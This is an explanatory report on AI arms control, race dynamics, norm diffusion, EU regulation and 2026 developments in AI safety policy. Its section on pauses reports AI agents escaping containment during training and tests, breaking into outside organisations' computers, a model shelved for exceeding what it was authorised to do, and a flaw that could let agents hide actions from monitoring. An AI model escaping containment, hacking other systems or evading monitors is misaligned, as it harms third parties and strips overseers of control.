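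In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so widespread that verifying an agreement would mean inspecting almost everything. Katzke and Futerman use an earlier version of the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they argue that states could ban superintelligence without opening every factory and bank to inspectors, because a project to build it would need exceptionally large data centres and no economy yet depends on it.

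Their distinction makes sense while only a giant data centre can train a frontier model. They concede that it would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made smaller training runs enough. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on computing power would then have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch more and smaller buildings each year.

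The threat of sabotage may also make verification harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this threat will push states to accept inspections, which would show that a data centre serves only ordinary customers. But an inspector who learns where the important computers are and how they are cooled has also learned how to attack them, so a government that expects sabotage has good reason to refuse inspection.

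The same writers disagree about what should happen when inspectors find a violation. Katzke and Futerman think fear of a renewed race and a war may be enough enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want very strong penalties, possibly severe economic sanctions, even for small breaches. Sanctions are the safer choice if any government might secretly see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether leaders see the danger

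A government acts on how likely and how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. In the simplified example, a leader who refuses any higher risk treats the catastrophe as about 167,000 times as bad as victory is good, while one who would accept a 15 percent risk treats it as at most 2.3 times as bad.

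Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in Compton's direction. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a poll that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. President Biden then required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

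This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public. But most of the official measures date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since cancelled Biden's order. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned, and they expect leaders without direct experience of the danger to dismiss it as science fiction. Real incidents may not change leaders' minds quickly. Trump dismissed the industry's appeals for regulation only two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

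Rendall and colleagues point out that disbelief makes preventive war less likely, because a government will not bomb a data centre to stop something it thinks is impossible. Disbelief also weakens both the threat of sabotage and the selfish reason to pause.

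## The argument that one state's moral example can restrain others

A government that does not fear losing control of AI has little selfish reason to hold back. It may still hold back if its officials come to think a certain use of AI is wrong, or if they expect other countries to despise them for it. Supporters of moral leadership hope one state's example can bring this about.

### Five ways an example could work

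Suppose Country 1 forbids its army to let AI choose targets without human approval. Country 2 might follow because its officials hear the arguments for the ban and are persuaded. They might disagree but follow anyway to protect their reputation, because they dislike being known as the country that lets machines decide whom to kill. They might have wanted such weapons only because they feared Country 1 was building them, so the ban reassures them. Engineers and officers in Country 2 might learn from foreign colleagues that following the rule is part of doing their job properly. Or an arms company that sells to both countries might build the approval step into every weapon it makes, because a second version would cost too much.

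Reassurance helps only in a trust dilemma, but persuasion and shame could also work in a prisoner's dilemma. Professional standards affect the people who build and operate the systems, whatever their ministers think. Market access affects a company's profits even if nobody's opinion changes.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) is the best-known account of persuasion and shame between states. It describes a life cycle of norms that begins when advocates try to convince governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, did this after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promote a treaty protecting wounded soldiers and the people who treat them.

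If the advocates win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have accepted it. Other states then adopt the norm quickly, in a cascade, often without any demand from their own citizens, because governments and campaigners praise states that join and criticise those that do not. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

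Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty states, about a third of those that existed, gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, states did this only under strong pressure from their own suffrage movements, but some later did it without any such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink give three reasons why states join a norm cascade. Citizens judge their government partly by what foreigners say about it, so a bad reputation abroad can weaken it at home. Leaders also want their country to belong and want to think well of themselves. Governments that are unsure of their international standing should therefore be the most eager to adopt new norms. But concern for status can also encourage an arms race. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that some developing states buy advanced weapons for prestige, and a government could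 want a frontier AI model for the same reason.

The theory explains past successes better than it predicts new ones. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to tell in advance where it will. They also call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines, for example, was not critical to banning them. By this standard the United States and China are both critical to any limit on frontier AI, and sixty other governments could not take their place.

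The content of a norm may also affect whether it spreads. Some scholars think norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the cause of the harm is obvious. A rule against weapons that kill civilians by mistake fits this description, but a limit on training very large models does not, because the harm lies in the future and campaigners have no victims to show. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that content explains so much, since he considers chemical weapons no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal. He thinks it helped that states had already prohibited poison. On his account, advocates of a limit on AI should connect it to a rule that governments already accept, such as the protection of civilians in war.

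Professions spread norms through training, which teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Ecologists advanced the Mediterranean clean-up partly by persuading governments to create agencies and staff them with other ecologists. Professional habits can also obstruct a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty projects because they could not quantify many of the benefits, and AI engineers might resist a safety rule for the same reason. Shared standards also depend on contact between colleagues, which becomes harder if, as reported, Beijing has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

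### Restraint as reassurance

A government that planned to race would also promise to hold back, so a rival needs better evidence than a promise. One kind is a costly signal, a sacrifice that a government would make only if it wanted mutual restraint.

The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma can show how this works. A cautious government has the payoffs of the trust dilemma, so it gets 8 if both countries hold back and 4 if both race. An ambitious government has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so it gets 9 if it races alone and 7 if both race. Country 2 is cautious but cannot tell which kind of government Country 1 has, and will race unless convinced that Country 1 is cautious.

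A cautious government gains 4 by convincing Country 2, because the outcome changes from a mutual race to mutual restraint. An ambitious government gains only 2, because it would race anyway and its payoff would rise from 7 to 9. A cautious government would therefore accept a sacrifice of 3 to convince Country 2 and an ambitious one would not, so Country 2 can believe a government that makes it. Both kinds of government would make a sacrifice of 1, so Country 2 could not use it to tell them apart.

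In practice, Country 1 cannot be sure of Country 2's intentions either. If Country 2 turns out to be ambitious, Country 1 has made its sacrifice for nothing and is holding back alone. The less Country 1 trusts its rival, the fewer signals are both convincing and worth the risk.

| Chance that Country 2 is cautious | Size of sacrifice that is convincing and worth making |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2 to 4 |
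| 80 percent | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 60 percent | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 50 percent or less | none |

Scholars disagree about how often states can find such a signal. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), some argue that rational states with good intentions always can. In this example, they can find one only if they already think the rival is more likely to be cautious than ambitious. Yoder and Haynes also note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure one another.

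A convincing signal of restraint in AI would have to harm a government that intended to race. Opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors would do this, as would passing a law that slowed its leading developers and that it could not quietly repeal.

A state may sometimes be able to reassure its rivals with words alone. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, finds that leaders can reveal good intentions by announcing them if companies under intense competition then make expensive changes in expectation of cooperation. If a government announced a pause in AI development, for example, its developers might cancel chip orders. A government that was lying would then have damaged its own side in the race it meant to win. But if developers doubted the announcement, they would keep their orders, and the announcement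 would not reassure anyone.

### Rules that spread through markets

The European Union can change how foreign companies behave without persuading them of anything. The law professor Anu Bradford described this in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and explained the conditions for it in *Exporting Standards* (2014).

The EU's market must be large compared with the other markets where a company could sell. European rules on recycling cars, for example, affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none there. The EU also needs regulators who can write workable rules and punish violations, and enough political support to make those rules stricter than anyone else's. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as sales to European consumers. Investors can move their money to another country,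 so strict financial rules may only drive business away. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to make a separate version of their product for Europe.

If all this is true, companies follow the European rule everywhere, which is the de facto Brussels effect. They may then ask their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors at home face the same costs. According to a book review from the Cato Institute, American technology companies first worried about the cost of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and later lobbied Congress to use it as a model. When another government copies a European rule, for this or any other reason, the Brussels effect is de jure.

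Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this theory to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. They compare a company's profit outside the EU from selling the compliant product with its profit from selling a different one. Suppose the ordinary product earns 100 outside the EU, while the compliant version would earn 97 and cost 2 more to run, leaving 95. If maintaining two versions costs 8, the company makes 92 by selling both, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If maintaining two versions costs 1, the company makes 99 by selling both, so it follows the EU rule only in the EU.

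A second version is expensive when compliance requires changes early in development, such as training the underlying model differently, but cheap when the company only has to show European users a notice that they are talking to a machine. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected some parts of the Act to spread more than others.

| Part of the proposed Act | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Would other governments copy it? |
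|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring by governments and on live facial recognition by police | Probably not | Unclear |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Perhaps, if it covers recommendation algorithms | Unclear |
| Requirements for AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Plausible |
| Requirements for software that hires and manages workers | Plausible | Plausible |
| Requirements for AI in policing, education and other mostly local uses | Probably not | Plausible |
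| Requirements affecting general-purpose models | Likely for some | Plausible |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weakly | Unclear |

They thought China was more likely than the American federal government to copy the Act, because China had often borrowed from European law. But they did not expect Beijing to limit its own use of AI. China's 2021 data protection law gives citizens GDPR-like protections against companies but none against the state.

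### Why market access is not moral influence

Companies that follow European rules for the sake of sales are responding to what Bradford calls "involuntary incentives", and many would prefer a different rule. Bradford also thinks that the EU's influence abroad is largely a by-product of building its own single market, and that European companies have wanted foreign competitors to face the same standards. None of this requires the EU to sacrifice anything to set an example.

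A company that complies with European rules only to reach European customers can stop if those customers become less important or if a separate version for other markets becomes cheaper. This commercial pressure does not apply to an army that builds its own targeting system, because it has no European customers to lose. Siegmann and Anderljung thought market forces were unlikely to spread the AI Act's bans, which express its clearest moral judgements. They saw a small chance that the bans would spread instead by changing what people elsewhere consider acceptable.

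A state can combine market power with moral argument. The EU can require human oversight for access to its market and also argue that any responsible developer should provide it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated practice can become a habit and then a norm. A company might start keeping safety records because doing so is profitable, and its engineers might come to feel ashamed not to keep them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the most important effect of the EU's AI Act might be to set the world's standard for responsible development.

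### What the sceptics say

Realists, who explain world politics by the competition of states for security, expect governments to drop any norm that makes them less safe, including one set by another state's moral example. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev calls it an established idea that cooperation is difficult at best in a world without a common government. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes describe them, go further and argue that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, so even two harmless states will end up competing.

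Assuming the worst can also be a mistake, because a government that races when its rival would have held back loses the benefits of mutual restraint. In the trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice once the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if being left behind were worth −10 instead of 2, the required likelihood would rise to 88 percent. The realist argument is strong where defeat would be a disaster and much weaker for software that screens job applicants. Finnemore and Sikkink chose the laws of war as one of their main cases because norms would be expected to matter least in security, and armies did agree to spare medical staff. However, the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning, so the case partly supports the realists as well.

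Restraint may also let a careless rival overtake a careful leader. The leader's example may then lose its appeal, because norms tend to spread from countries that others regard as successful. A leader can avoid part of this problem by choosing limits that give its rival no advantage. For example, a government that refuses to use AI to score its own citizens does not weaken its army. If a limit does affect military power, the leader can promise to keep it only while its rival does the same, which is safer but closer to bargaining than to moral leadership.

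Sceptics also regard many declarations as empty, or as self-interest disguised as principle. Beijing took this view of Amodei's proposal to slow down, which would have kept American companies ahead. A rule proposed for selfish reasons can still be a good rule, but it is poor evidence of good intentions. Even insincere declarations can have some effect. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them. Campaigners can use such explanations to hold a government to its word, but such pressure is slow, and the United States kept the mines.

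The hardest objection to answer is that states without frontier developers give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and Washington and Beijing learn nothing about each other from the promise. The EU's rules do involve a commercial sacrifice. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent. But this is little evidence of whether a great power could safely accept a military sacrifice.

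Less powerful states can still start a norm. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, but doing so did not put them at risk of losing a war. States whose companies make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, have more influence over AI than their lack of frontier developers suggests, although that influence comes from controlling supplies, not from moral example.

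### Three tests of real influence

One test of a state's influence by example is whether anyone adopts its rule without being bound by it. A developer with no European customers that follows an EU rule is better evidence of influence than a French company that is legally required to, though the developer may have reached the rule independently. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that governments facing the same problem may write similar laws without copying one another. Similar laws can also come from a shared source. Some scholars credit the worldwide spread of European data protection rules to an earlier Council of Europe convention, which also influenced the EU's own law. Borrowed wording and records of how officials drafted a rule are therefore better evidence of influence than resemblance alone.

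Influence should change what people do as well as what they sign. More than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products. But the directive led to few significant lawsuits even in the EU, so Siegmann and Anderljung suspect that copying it had little practical effect. In AI, evidence of changed conduct would be a delayed release, a cancelled project or a refused contract, not a new ethics code.

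The hardest test is whether the change lasts once it becomes a disadvantage. A company that complied for profit should stop when compliance loses money, and a government that held back because it felt reassured should resume racing when its rival looks threatening. A norm that people have internalised should last longer. An army that requires human approval for each strike passes this test if it keeps the rule even when jamming cuts the link to its operators and the enemy's drones need no operator.

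## Evidence on whether competition has lowered safety standards

The models of AI races assume that competitors will give up some safety to go faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people do this by putting them in an artificial race and recording their choices.

### An artificial race

People recruited online played in 172 pairs, each person acting as a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average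 length was nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

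Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected less Unsafe play in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a separate task, to predict their choices. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups instead chose Unsafe about equally often, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

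The rules of the game may help explain the first result. The table gives the average winnings, calculated from those rules, in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Unsafe choices in nine rounds | 10 percent group | 60 percent group | 90 percent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it carries a risk of only 10 percent even in the group with a 90 percent maximum risk. A high maximum risk is a strong deterrent to choosing Unsafe every time, but it hardly deters anyone from choosing it once. The rival can then catch up by making an Unsafe choice too.

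After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, so being ahead may not have made that player more careful. Patterns that researchers find after looking at the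 data can also arise by chance, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

It is hard to draw conclusions about states from this experiment. Every player had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the argument that self-interest can restrain states depends on fear of a disaster that would reach both sides. The players also had no generals, voters or treaties to consider.

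The results do fit one part of the theory, since the players reacted to each other, as in a security dilemma, more clearly than to the level of danger. They were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it, which slightly supports the idea that restraint can spread by example. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that each choice depended on the whole history of the game, so they cannot say that one player's move caused the next. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, funded Han.

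### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that AI developers or "state-like actors" race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

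The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the figure covers economic disasters as well as mass death.

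The experts thought the chance would fall to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study, if governments and companies made sensible, affordable efforts to reduce risks. This offers limited reassurance, because the experts had to assume that these efforts would happen, and competition is supposed to discourage them.

The study records informed worry but does not test whether competition lowers standards. Its definition of the risk includes the claim that racing leads to unsafe releases, and it does not distinguish companies from states. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts were not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. When each panel member chose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. Han is one of the study's many co-authors, so the study is not fully independent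 of the experiment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

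Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a published safety plan, regular risk reports and some outside review. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

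Anthropic's weakening of a safety commitment is the clearest case of eroding standards in 2026, because the company gave competition as the reason. That explanation closely matches the theory that competition lowers safety standards. A company that found its promise inconvenient might have given the same reason, since competition sounds more respectable than profit. But Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution, so admitting the change risked damaging that reputation.

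The competition it described was between developers rather than countries. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so domestic competition is probably the more direct cause. Rivalry with China may have contributed indirectly, as an argument against regulation.

A weaker promise does not prove that any model became less safe. Proving that would require identifying a release that the old policy would have stopped. But the episode does show how little a voluntary promise constrains a company. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times, according to the changelog of its latest version.

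### China as a reason not to regulate

The politicians and companies whom Abiri quotes made this argument up to 2025, and President Trump continued it in 2026. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (NPR/KDLG, 2026) describes him as adamant that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

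That condition is revealing. If fear of China were the only obstacle to regulation, rules that bound both countries equally would remove it. Trump's objection about lost wealth would remain even if the United States had no rival. He has not given up the language of a race either, and repeated on the same day that "whoever wins SI wins". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

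His change of tone may have had domestic causes. NPR links the announcement to a growing number of technology failures in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. China's willingness to talk may have mattered too. It is too early to tell whether the guardrails will become rules that companies have to obey.

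### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 26 February 2026, two days after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up two ethical limits on military use of Claude, its family of models. The company let the American armed forces use Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he had given Amodei three days to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives this account.

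On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered that the company's products be removed from its systems within 180 days. Contractors also faced limits on using Claude in military work.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had unlawfully punished the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not use the disagreement to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business.

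On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company had campaigned for AI safety. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

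Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that Anthropic is still "definitely" a risk.

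Foreign rivalry probably did not cause this dispute. The Pentagon worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. An army with no serious enemy would also want equipment that obeys it. Hegseth's announcement in September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command suggests that rivalry may make the demand more urgent, but that is a guess about motives.

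Competition between American companies limits what a company can achieve by refusing the Pentagon's demand, because the Pentagon can switch to another supplier, although this competition did not produce the demand. A company's ethical limit therefore restrains the state only if other capable companies keep the same limit. The military also continued to use Claude after the talks collapsed, relying on the models in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

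By Anthropic's own estimate, its exclusion after its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes. On 19 November the company nevertheless raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. A company with many other customers could evidently afford to keep its limits, but a smaller one that sold mainly to the armed forces might have had to give way. Every other supplier could also see from the supply chain label what a refusal could cost.

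### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in 2026, after AI agents at both companies got past the limits meant to contain them during training and tests. Some of the agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August.

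OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and tightened its limits on internet access.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

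These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument about rivalry, which holds that competition prevents any developer from stopping. OpenAI stopped despite having competitors at home and in China, because of its own systems' behaviour and the prospect of lawsuits, investigations and angry customers if that behaviour continued.

These cases are weaker evidence against the more careful version of the claim. The pause lasted eleven days, about 5 percent of a seven-month lead over China, so it risked little. Developers also have selfish reasons to fix failures of this kind. A harder test would be a pause of many months over a danger that mainly threatened people who were not customers. The shelved release comes closer, since it meant giving up sales for an unknown period, but customers would also have been unhappy with GPT-6.1 Astra if they could not control it.

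Outsiders also cannot tell whether 11 days was long enough. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified the repairs. OpenAI may have resumed because its systems were safe, because its competitors were still training, or both.

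### Promises between competitors

In the September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI had copied a competitor's caution, much as some players in the experiment switched to Safe after their rival did. However, letting in evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and neither company promised to slow down alone.

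On 29 September, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

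Such an agreement addresses the problem Anthropic described in February, because companies do not lose ground to one another if they all accept the same checks. Chinese developers are not part of it, so it can reduce the pressure that domestic competition puts on safety, but not the pressure from foreign competition. Its terms also cover supervision but not the speed of development, so a company could satisfy its auditor without slowing the training of its next model.

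Even domestically, the accord's success depends on whether the companies think they face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. A credible auditor may be enough in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma would require a penalty, and the accord has none.

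## Evidence on whether one jurisdiction's codes and laws change developers elsewhere

Governments, companies and professional bodies wrote ethics codes for AI years before legislatures regulated it. Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of these codes in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). They found growing agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differed over what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Two banks could sign the same code without changing their lending software, even if one calls its software fair because it makes equally few mistakes about men and women, and the other because it lends to both equally often.

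### Whether a code changes what developers choose

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) experimentally tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that first adopted a code for software developers in 1972.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most of them taken from questions developers had posted online, and in each either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

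The code made no statistically significant difference for students or professionals in any of the 11 situations. In one, the developer could take the company's data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay, as did 32 of the 34 who had not.

The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested the text of the code rather than a general reminder to behave well. Results from other professions are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect.

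A follow-up result may matter more for regulators. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while some of the other students were. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but they may also have remembered that the scandal cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. If so, a punished violation influences developers more than a list of principles does.

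### What companies did after promising

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

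The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure, which is only part of conduct. A company may guard its weights well and publish little about how, since the details would help a thief, and some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so they may already have been doing most of this work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they have changed because of a commitment, which would help to show what effect the commitments had.

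### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control.

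Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and a company that signs it must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

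The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories, which include most of the leading American developers but no major Chinese ones.

| Response to the Code | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | None of the major ones |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | None |
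| Did not sign | Meta | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the AI Act when they offer their models in the EU, and must show that they comply by means other than the Code. The Code is not a clean test of moral influence, because the law binds companies whether or not they sign.

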